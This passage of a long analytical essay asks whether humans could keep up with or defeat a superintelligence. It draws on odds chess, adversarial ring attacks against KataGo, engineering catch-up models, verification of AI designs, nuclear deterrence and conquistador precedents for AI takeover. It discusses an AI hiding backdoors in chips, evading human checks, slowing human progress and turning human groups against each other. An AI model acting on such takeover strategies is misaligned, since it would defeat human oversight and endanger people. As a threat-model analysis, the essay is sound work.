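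Leela moved at blitz speed even with the extra time, and one home computer played up to 12 of the games at once. So the humans gained 600 points just by having longer to think about each move. Grandmaster Liang's match shows the same effect. He won none of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds, but the overall result in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) implies that he won one and drew three of the other four.

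The players still had to be very accurate to win. In every game they won with an extra rook, their accuracy score, which measures how closely a player's moves match a strong program's, was at least 97 per cent. Some players scored over 90 per cent and lost. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something.

The online results may make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which analyses Leela's games at larger handicaps, suggests that people who start winning move on to something harder, while those who keep losing keep playing. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The prize money and long games in Jerusalem should have reduced these problems. The Jerusalem result could understate Leela's strength, because most of the players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

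Extra pieces are also worth more to people who know how to use them. titotal quotes Kaufman as saying that when he gives his students an extra knight, they need a rating of about 1800 to break even with his 2400, so the knight is worth about 600 points to them. Between average eight-year-olds, he thinks it would be worth perhaps 50, because both sides keep losing pieces by accident.

A commenter under the analysis had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. After losing repeatedly, he beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once most of its other pieces were gone too, he could check each of its few possible moves and make sure he was safe. He thinks superhuman search gains much more from many possible moves than from few. If so, the weaker side should try to reduce the number of possible moves, for example by exchanging pieces.

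### Weak strategies that beat strong go programs

Wang and his colleagues beat KataGo, the strongest superhuman go program publicly available at the time, without being given any extra stones.

 

A program called the adversary learned to beat the Go program KataGo by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it, learning only from its own moves. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

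The adversary plays go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn the trick and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. So a program that has played millions of games can still miss a simple consequence of the rules.

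It is hard to repair this weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | What happened when researchers trained a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo also practises on positions from the attack | The original adversary stopped winning, but after more training it won 92% of games |
| Nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary take turns to adapt | A new adversary won 81%, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
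| A different type of neural network | Ring attacks still beat it |

KataGo did better in some of these tests when it searched further ahead, but most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring. Beginners can learn to defend against all of them once someone explains the idea.

These results count against the belief that a superintelligence would have no weaknesses that people could exploit. But the researchers had advantages that people might not have in a real conflict. They could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy that didn't learn from its defeats, and they used another program to find the weakness. People could try the same thing against a hostile AI only if they had a copy of it to practice against.

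### Flaws in software

People wrote the rules of software themselves, and anyone can read the source code of many important programs. A security flaw usually exists because the programmers didn't notice a consequence of their code. The Shellshock flaw, for example, was in Bash, a program on most Linux computers, from 1989 until someone found it in 2014. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

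Programmers can generally understand and repair such a flaw once someone points it out, so an attack based on it is unanticipated but not unrecognisable. Understanding the attack afterwards is only a partial defence, though, because the repair comes too late for anyone whose computer has already been hacked.

Programmers can sometimes rule out whole classes of surprise by keeping a program small. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. It has about 8,700 lines of code, whereas Linux has tens of millions. The proof relies on the hardware working correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed security flaws in processors, affecting most of Intel's chips since 1995, so a correct proof about a program may not cover everything the machine running it can do.

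### What board games leave out

A chess player can't add rooks during the game, except by promoting a pawn. In a longer conflict, each side could build more machines, and an early lead might grow or disappear depending on who could build faster.

Chess players can also hide nothing from each other except their plans. titotal says that hidden information, betrayal, new technology and a much larger choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. A commenter on his post adds that a superintelligence wouldn't let humans know there was a fight until it was sure of winning. But titotal also points out that humans could start with far more than a 30 per cent advantage, particularly if they caught the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

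Some games include production and secrecy. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, even with limits on how fast it could act. But StarCraft's designers fixed the list of units in advance, so neither side could invent a new one.

The odds matches also barred players from using computers. A club player with an extra rook and Stockfish to choose her moves would beat Leela almost every time. titotal similarly suggests that in real conflicts, people working with a less intelligent AI they could control might defeat a more intelligent one they couldn't. This would depend on whether their AI was reliable and how far ahead the other one was. In chess that gap can be small, because anyone can download a program nearly as strong as the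 best in the world.

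## Whether humans could keep up in engineering

Physical limits seem to give humans some hope of keeping up with a superintelligence. If every technology has a maximum, whoever is ahead must slow down near it, because there is less left to gain. Humans who keep working will then catch up, even if they are slower. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how long catching up would take.

### How long catching up would take

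The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are made up. Suppose one number measures how good each side's technology is, and physics sets its maximum at C. Both sides start at zero, and each makes progress in proportion to the distance it still has to go. After t years, a side has reached

C(1 − e^(−rt))

where r is its speed. Let r be 1 per year for the AI and 0.1 per year for humans.

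| Years | AI, share of the limit | Humans, share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 2.6 | 93% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 23 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The gap between the two sides is C(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t)). It grows until t = ln 10/0.9, or about 2.6 years, when it reaches about 70 per cent of the limit. It then shrinks until the two sides are practically equal.

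But humans take ten times as long as the AI to reach any given level. If a machine becomes possible only at 80 per cent of the limit, the AI can build it after 1.6 years and humans after 16. For more than 14 years only the AI can build it, and the limit doesn't protect anyone during that time.

The tenfold difference in speed is only a guess. In an essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make slow progress, because it is hard to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. If the AI were only twice as fast as humans, with r at 0.2, the gap would never exceed 25 per cent of the limit.

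Humans fare much worse if the limit is very distant. Suppose it is 100 times as high but both sides initially improve at the same pace as before, which makes each r 100 times smaller. The gap then widens for 256 years, and humans take 2,300 years to reach 90 per cent of the limit. The limit would have almost no effect over any period that people could plan for. Computing may be like this, because chips are so far from their physical limits, whereas gas turbines are already close to theirs.

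The illustration also assumes that the AI doesn't interfere with human progress. If the AI stopped all human progress when the gap was widest, humans would stay at 23 per cent permanently. If it only halved their speed from then on, they would reach 90 per cent after 43 years instead of 23. It could halve their speed without violence, for example by buying up scarce materials.

On the other hand, followers don't have to discover everything for themselves. Suppose humans also learn from the AI's machines, so that their technology improves each year by

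0.1 × (C − H) + 0.4 × (A − H)

where H is the level humans have reached and A is the AI's level. The gap now peaks at 45 per cent of the limit, and humans reach 90 per cent after 5.7 years. How well humans could keep up therefore depends heavily on how easily they could copy.

### Copying what the leader builds

Rivals have taken anything from a few months to more than a decade to match a new technology.

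| Technology | Leader | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany | 3 to 5 years |
| Stealth fighter, in service | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind | A small academic team | 7 months, for a near match |
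| Leading AI models, 2026 | Developers of closed models | Developers of open models | 4 months on average |

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. They compare the battleship with the stealth fighter. HMS Dreadnought had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building its own warships for little more than a decade, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had ignored intelligence about the new design and held back research on turbines. German shipyards caught up anyway, partly because they could borrow from other industries. The steelmaker Krupp, for example, made six-inch armour about as strong as eight-inch British armour.

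China had more advantages when it set out to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter. Its economy was growing much faster than Germany's had, it could buy foreign technology, and its spies stole a lot of data. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that China's stealth fighter, the J-20, was still inferior twenty years after the project began.

One reason they give is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A design with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Nearly all are harmless, but the builders have to know which ones aren't. Small errors also matter more. Three screws sticking out slightly from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

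Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers pick it up through practice and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left or retired. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

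Even with complete instructions, people trying to keep up may lack the tools to follow them. Soviet spies found out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.

Robert Farley, who studies military technology, raised two objections. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports his argument that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, so it may be a poor comparison for the F-22. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he also points out that simpler weapons, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are within reach of many industrialised countries.

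China has also done better than many Americans expected. In June 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, predicted that it would have no stealth aircraft in 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) argues that the United States still completely dominates the air. But CAPSS (2025), an Indian military think tank, expects China's air force to be the first to fly next-generation fighters. The difficulty of copying gave the United States about a decade, which may not have been enough to keep it ahead.

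AI companies have copied each other much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

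Open models may lag closed ones by almost twice as long as public benchmarks show, according to a forum post, *How far behind are open models?* For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute put the delay at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6 to 7 months for October 2026. All of these delays are shorter than the year or more that open models took to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

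Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains how followers manage this. Once one company shows that something is possible, others put more effort into it. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several times less computing power. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Epoch roughly estimates that such training could make a follower several times more efficient, though probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

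A leader could make all of this harder by keeping its best models to itself, and could use them to speed up its own research. A four-month delay also matters more if the leader is moving faster. If some measure of the leader's technology doubled every four months, a follower four months behind would trail by a factor of two. If it doubled every week, the factor would be more than 100,000.

In all of these cases, people were copying other people who had much the same abilities and training. Germany could build dreadnoughts quickly because it already had good steelworks and instrument makers. Humans trying to copy a superintelligence's factory might be more like the Soviet engineers with the propeller instructions, except that they would have nobody to buy the machines from.

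Software is an exception, because an AI's tacit knowledge is stored in a file of numbers. Anyone who copied the file would have all of that knowledge, whereas a spy who stole the plans for a fighter jet would not get its builders' tacit knowledge. But running the file would give people a second superintelligence, which might not work for them any more reliably than the first.

### Checking what the leader designs

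Humans may not need to copy a superintelligence's methods if they can use its designs. Even if they could never have invented a design themselves, they could still build and test it, and use the known laws of physics to work out much of what to measure.

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers given only their product. A computer can check a correct answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. In 2020, researchers needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core to factor a number of this kind with only 250 digits. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives more familiar examples, such as a Sudoku puzzle, or a website that took engineers years to write but that anyone can see is working.

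In engineering, checking a result is often easier than finding it. An engineer may have to try thousands of alloys to find a strong one, but a buyer only has to pull one sample until it breaks. If a superintelligence delivered a long cable as strong as flawless graphene, a student with a testing machine could confirm its strength in an afternoon.

Checking isn't always easier than designing, though. Anyone can write a computer program that stops, but Turing proved, as described earlier, that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. An engineer could reject any design she can't check and ask for a clearer one. That is a good policy for a single buyer, but if the best designs are hard to check, a competitor who accepts them anyway will get better machines, at least until one fails.

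It is also much easier to check that a machine does something than that it never does anything else. Suppose a superintelligence designs a control chip for power stations and hides a circuit in it that shuts the station down when the chip receives one particular 128-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible numbers at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, so the chip would pass every ordinary test. Engineers could look for the circuit instead, but that would be difficult if the layout were as hard to interpret as those of the machine-designed radio chips.

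Even if nobody plants a flaw, testing a part enough to show that it is reliable can take too long. To be 95 per cent sure that a part fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer has to see it work about three million times in a row. That takes five weeks if each test lasts a second, but about 8,000 years if each lasts a day, in which case she has to test many copies at once or rely on theory.

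Theory helps less when only a long simulation, or a long wait, can show what a design will do. A new plastic might become brittle after 30 years, or a microbe released to clean up oil might evolve to eat something else. Engineers often speed up ageing by heating a sample, but the result is misleading if heat damages the sample differently than time would. If the design's behaviour is computationally irreducible, people checking it have no shortcut that avoids simulating it step by step. A superintelligence would face the same obstacle, but it might already have run the simulation.

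### Unaided humans and humans with tools they can trust

People could use other AIs to help check a superintelligence's work. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can't reliably evaluate a large program written by an AI, because they miss subtle bugs, but can judge fairly easily whether a possible bug is real if another AI points it out. Similarly, an engineer who would never find the hidden circuit in the control chip could confirm it in minutes once a second AI told her which number to send.

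Flaws that people have hidden on purpose provide some evidence for this. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers wrote innocent-looking code that did something harmful, and readers who missed the trick could usually see it once somebody explained it. But the contestants were human, and a superintelligence might hide flaws that take months to understand even with an explanation. A weaker AI might not find those flaws at all. When it reports nothing, the engineer can't tell whether the design is sound or the AI missed a flaw.

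The tools also have to be trustworthy. If they are copies of the superintelligence, or have learned from its answers, as many open models learn from closed ones, they might share its blind spots or deliberately overlook its flaws. An engineer can reduce this risk by using tools with different origins and by planting flaws to see which tools catch them. However, planted flaws test a tool only on the kinds of flaw people already know how to plant.

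In the illustration at the start of the section, unaided humans, with r at 0.1, fall behind by as much as 70 per cent of the limit and take 23 years to reach 90 per cent of it. If AI tools raised r to 0.5, humans would fall behind by at most 25 per cent of the limit and would reach 90 per cent of it in 4.6 years.

People get that increase only if they don't have to redo the tools' work. Suppose a tool does an engineering job in a tenth of the time a person would take, but a person then spends a fifth of the original time checking it. The job now takes three-tenths of the original time, so people work about 3.3 times as fast instead of ten times as fast. If checking takes as long as doing the job without the tool, the tool saves no time.

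Unaided humans could therefore test many of a superintelligence's simpler machines, and might copy some of them years later. To keep pace, people would almost certainly need AI tools that are nearly as capable as the superintelligence and that they have good reason to trust. The laws of physics don't guarantee that anyone will have such tools in time.

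## Whether humans could hold their own in a war

In the previous section's catch-up model, humans eventually match an AI that improves faster than they do, but in a war they might not have enough time to catch up. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, so people use physics, military theory and history to argue about the outcome.

Pessimists think a superintelligence could win without discovering any new physics. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of humans have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, even though their brains were much the same. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could beat the combined forces of the world if they attacked.

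Sceptics reply that war takes matter, energy, numbers and organisation, which nobody can produce just by thinking. An AI that existed only in a data centre would start with no army. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz studied past battles and concluded that even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat a European army twice the size of his own. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a country can use less of its strength the further away its enemy is.

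### How far numbers can make up for quality

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how an army could trade quality against numbers. Suppose two armies of A and B soldiers shoot at each other. Each soldier in the first army disables α enemies a day, and each soldier in the second disables β. The armies then shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

It follows that αA² and βB² always fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. Whichever is larger at the start stays larger, and that side wins. By Lanchester's square law, then,

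strength = quality × numbers²

An army twice as large as its enemy can match soldiers who are each four times as effective. If a superintelligence's machines were each a hundred times as effective as a human soldier, humans would need ten soldiers for every machine to match them. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also gives the enemy more soldiers to defeat.

The law assumes that every soldier can see and hit any enemy, switches to a new target as soon as one falls, and never retreats. If the armies fire blindly into an area instead, a larger army packed into the same space takes more hits. Its strength then rises only in proportion to its numbers, so humans would need four times as many soldiers to offset a fourfold advantage in quality.

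The law also assumes that both armies fight all at once. An army of 1,000 would lose to 1,400 equally good soldiers. But if its commander can fight the enemy in two separate groups of 700, one after the other, the army beats the first group with about 714 soldiers left and the second with about 141 left. A superintelligence that was better at predicting and coordinating movements could win this way without better weapons, as could a good human general.

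Missiles make small advantages matter more. In 1995 Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, published a model of battles between ships that fire missiles and also shoot them down. Suppose each side has ten ships, and each ship can fire four missiles and stop three. Of the 40 missiles fired at each side, ten get through. If one side's ships could stop four each, none would get through to them, but ten of their own would still hit the enemy. If each ship fired ten missiles, the same improvement would only reduce the hits from 70 to 60. A modest advantage is decisive only when the two sides are already close to the point where defenses stop every missile.

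Real battles don't follow these formulas closely. Robert Helmbold compared battles since 1600 and found that the ratio of the two sides' numbers was a poor guide to who would win. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces usually matters more than its technology. An army that spreads out, hides, keeps reserves behind the front and moves only while its own fire pins the enemy down is much harder to hit, even with very good weapons.

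In March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines in France with hardly any tanks, after more than three years of near deadlock. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks, after a huge air bombardment, and failed to break through a German defence arranged in depth. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle attributes this to the combination of better weapons and Iraqi mistakes. Some Iraqi crews piled loose sand in front of their tanks, which showed the Americans where they were and didn't stop the shells.

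Biddle's finding suggests that humans could offset much of the advantage of better weapons by hiding and dispersing well. But using forces well depends on planning, training and coordination, and no known physical limit prevents a superintelligence from being far better than humans at these. Physical limits on weapons therefore protect humans less than they seem to.

### Limits that neither side can escape

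Even a perfect laser beam spreads out as it travels. If a round mirror of diameter D focuses light of wavelength λ on a target at distance z, the radius of the spot is about

1.22 λz/D

A laser with a 1-metre mirror and a wavelength of 1 micrometre would make a spot about 1.2 metres in radius at 1,000 kilometres. With one megawatt of power, it would light that spot about 130 times as brightly as the Sun does in space. At twice the distance, the spot would be a quarter as bright. A superintelligence could use a larger mirror, a shorter wavelength or more power, but so could humans, and either side would have to build the equipment.

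A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, because it has to travel about 20,000 kilometres and can't go faster than light. This delay hardly affects people, who take about 200 milliseconds to react. But an AI that thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's illustration, could do as much thinking in 67 milliseconds as a person does in 11 minutes. If it directed machines all over the world from one place, it would face pauses that were long by its own standards. It would probably let copies of itself make decisions locally, which is easier if the copies share its goals.

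Land-based missiles take up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the same AI could do nearly seven months' worth of human thinking. That would help it choose among the weapons it already had, but half an hour is far too short to build new ones.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one, as long as enough of them would survive an attack to strike back. An attacker could remove this threat by destroying all the weapons first, blocking the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in an interview with the career advice charity 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't make any of these methods reliable enough.

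Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, mainly because of physics. Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. Even at 10,000 cycles a second, far below the frequencies radar uses, a radio wave loses nearly two-thirds of its strength every 2.5 metres. After 100 metres, only about 6 × 10^-18 of its strength is left, and better software can't make up for a loss that large.

Searchers therefore rely mostly on sound. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) explains that sound's path through the ocean depends on temperature, salinity and currents, so the distance at which a navy can hear a submarine varies with these conditions. A superintelligence would know the equations for sound, but it would still have to measure the conditions to work out that distance.

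Software can help find submarines by picking out fainter sounds, but the other side can make its submarines quieter. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a listener who can detect a signal ten times fainter hears about 3.2 times as far. Making the submarine ten times quieter cancels that gain. Modern submarines are already so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) points out that searchers also face a trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Suppose a network of sensors checks a million sounds a day and mistakes one in a thousand for a submarine. It will report about a thousand submarines a day that aren't there, even if only ten are at sea. The defender can make this worse with decoys and jamming. Better sensors may even help defenders more, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near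 its own coast than across an ocean. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

Sanchez (2026) similarly concludes in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* that a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of submarine sounds would improve detection, and only gradually.

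Others disagree. Asia Times reports a prediction that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, and mentions Chinese articles about a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines. Even 5 per cent might not be low enough. If ten submarines each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

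Stopping the missiles is also hard, because warheads spend most of their flight coasting through space. There is no air there to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon can follow the same path as a warhead. AI might get better at telling them apart, but it would need data on the decoys, which the other side has good reason to hide or falsify.

A defence against a large attack would also have to be almost perfect. If it had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 warheads, independently of the others, its chance of stopping them all would be about one in 29,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, its chance of missing any given warhead could be no more than about one in 1,900.

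Today's missile defences fall far short of this. Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) assessed them for the American Physical Society in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the society doesn't expect the system that intercepts warheads in space to be reliable within 15 years against anything beyond the simplest attacks, those by a few unsophisticated missiles. *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk at a 2026 physics meeting, notes that decades of work and tens of billions of dollars haven't produced a system that has proved reliable against a realistic threat.

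President Trump's planned missile defense system, Golden Dome, has an announced cost of $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. Winter-Levy mentions a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but couldn't stop Russia's.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has protected deterrence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. But if AI did most of the design, testing and administration for only one side, and cut the cost of its interceptors to $100,000 each, that side could afford more interceptors than its rival could afford missiles.

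The argument is sound, but Pimpale's example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, and he predicts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys cost much less. Even that would be difficult. In the accounts of two American rocket companies that Pimpale examines, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. Eliminating all other spending would cut costs only two- or threefold, so production would have to become much cheaper too.

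Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited money. Lalwani says that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so finding them wouldn't be enough to destroy them. Winter-Levy adds that nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine at once, or test malware on a rival's real nuclear command network. The attacker would have to rely on a simulation built from incomplete information, and any leader who acted on it would be risking the whole country if it were wrong.

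Both accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion, because their argument assumes the other side has time to respond. They are also discussing countries that use AI against each other, rather than a superintelligence acting for itself. Nuclear weapons would deter such a superintelligence only if they could destroy something it needed. An AI that depended on a few data centres and on power stations run by people would have a lot to lose, although attacking it might kill enormous numbers of people. An AI with copies hidden in many countries would be harder to deter.

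### How fast automated industry could grow

A superintelligence that wanted its own sensors, interceptors or army would need factories. Tivy (2023) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* that AI could run mines and factories staffed entirely by robots, which would make all their own parts. In his view, humans would then lose even if the change was slow and they saw it coming, because the result depends only on "the relative balance of capabilities".

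Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have estimated how quickly such an industry could grow. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Most of the increase would come from more productive workers, better-run companies and more people doing manual work. At this stage AI would still depend on people, who could refuse to cooperate.

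Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, though it could take a few years. One basis for this estimate is that US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into new factories, the value of those buildings and machines would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

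Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives five months, or about a year after allowing for complications.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought's researchers estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They use animals to estimate an upper limit on the speed of growth. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

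Suppose an AI starts with one per cent as many fighting machines as humans have, and human forces grow by 3 per cent a year. The table shows how long the AI would take to catch up if its machines kept doubling at a constant rate and nobody attacked first. The last column uses Lanchester's square law and assumes that each of the AI's machines is four times as effective.

| Doubling time | Time to match human numbers | Time to match human strength with fourfold quality |
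|---|---|---|
| 6 years (the latest doubling of the world's robots) | 54 years | 46 years |
| 2 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 6 years |
| 6 weeks (rats) | 9 months | 8 months |
| 5 days (fruit flies) | 33 days | 28 days |

If the AI's machines were four times as good, it would need only one fewer doubling in their number. The time each doubling takes matters far more, so production may decide the war. Physical limits wouldn't stop the growth early. Forethought's researchers calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies. That is a billion times as many as people have built so far, or about 30 doublings.

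There are good reasons to doubt the faster rates. A calculation based on the value of factories treats their output as interchangeable, but a car plant can't make the machines that make computer chips. If robots could double every year but the supply of chips doubled only every three years, robot production would soon slow to the same rate. Forethought's researchers accept that any equipment that improves slowly and has no substitute could hold back the rest. They are less worried about raw materials, because shortages have never stopped the whole economy from growing. But an economy that doubled every few weeks would have much less time to find substitutes.

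Rats and fruit flies, like the bacteria described earlier, are a poor guide to how fast factories could multiply. They only have to copy themselves, whereas an industry that supported an army would have to make thousands of different products. The first mines and factories would also be large, immobile and easy to find. Humans who recognised the danger could attack them or cut off their electricity while humans still had far more weapons. They would be much less likely to act if the factories belonged to highly profitable companies, or to a government that wanted the weapons for itself.

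### The wonder weapon problem

A superintelligence wouldn't need to outproduce humans if it had a single weapon that decided the war at once. Mitre (2025), of the research organisation RAND, calls this the problem of wonder weapons in his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. His example is an AI so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers that it could use a cyberattack to disable all the enemy's means of striking back.

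Such a weapon would need no new physics, and it would need few factories because copying software costs almost nothing. Lanchester's law describes fights in which each side wears the other down gradually, so it doesn't apply to an attack that disables one side before it can respond. The software flaws described earlier make Mitre's example plausible, but a country's most important military networks are better protected than most computers, and many have backups that run on different software.

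Superior weapons don't always win wars. In 1944 Germany brought the first jet fighters into service. They were much faster than any Allied propeller fighter, but Germany built only about 1,400 and didn't have enough fuel or trained pilots to use most of them. Germany made about 40,000 military aircraft of all kinds in 1944, while the United States made about 96,000.

The atomic bomb was a wonder weapon that worked, and Japan had no answer to it. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. A superintelligence might not give its opponents four years, particularly if it expected them to copy the weapon.

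Mitre also points out that, historically, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated France, which had more tanks, many with thicker armour. Germany had grouped its tanks into fast-moving divisions and equipped them with radios. Humans might similarly make better use of a superintelligence's invention than the superintelligence does, but only if they could get hold of it. The superintelligence might also be better at organisation than they are.

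### What past conquests show

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines three cases in which small forces took over large regions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital within three years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade.

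Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquerors' success. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but their enemies could still kill them, and the Portuguese fought people whose weapons were much like their own. He believes the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had learned from earlier expeditions, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such an enemy. He concludes that an AI might not need more power than the rest of the world combined, or any new physical technology, to win.

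The figures for Mexico support him on diplomacy. At the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. By Lanchester's square law, without allies each Spaniard would have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match even 80,000 of them. With allies, the Spanish side could have roughly matched the Aztecs in number. The allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. An AI could likewise try helping one group of people defeat another.

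Some readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even the loss of 90 per cent of a population would explain only a small part of the enormous differences in size between the two sides. That underestimates the effect of an epidemic, because an army that has lost its leaders can't use its remaining soldiers. But disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, and it doesn't explain how he recruited them. Kokotajlo says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading several histories of the conquests hasn't changed his overall opinion.

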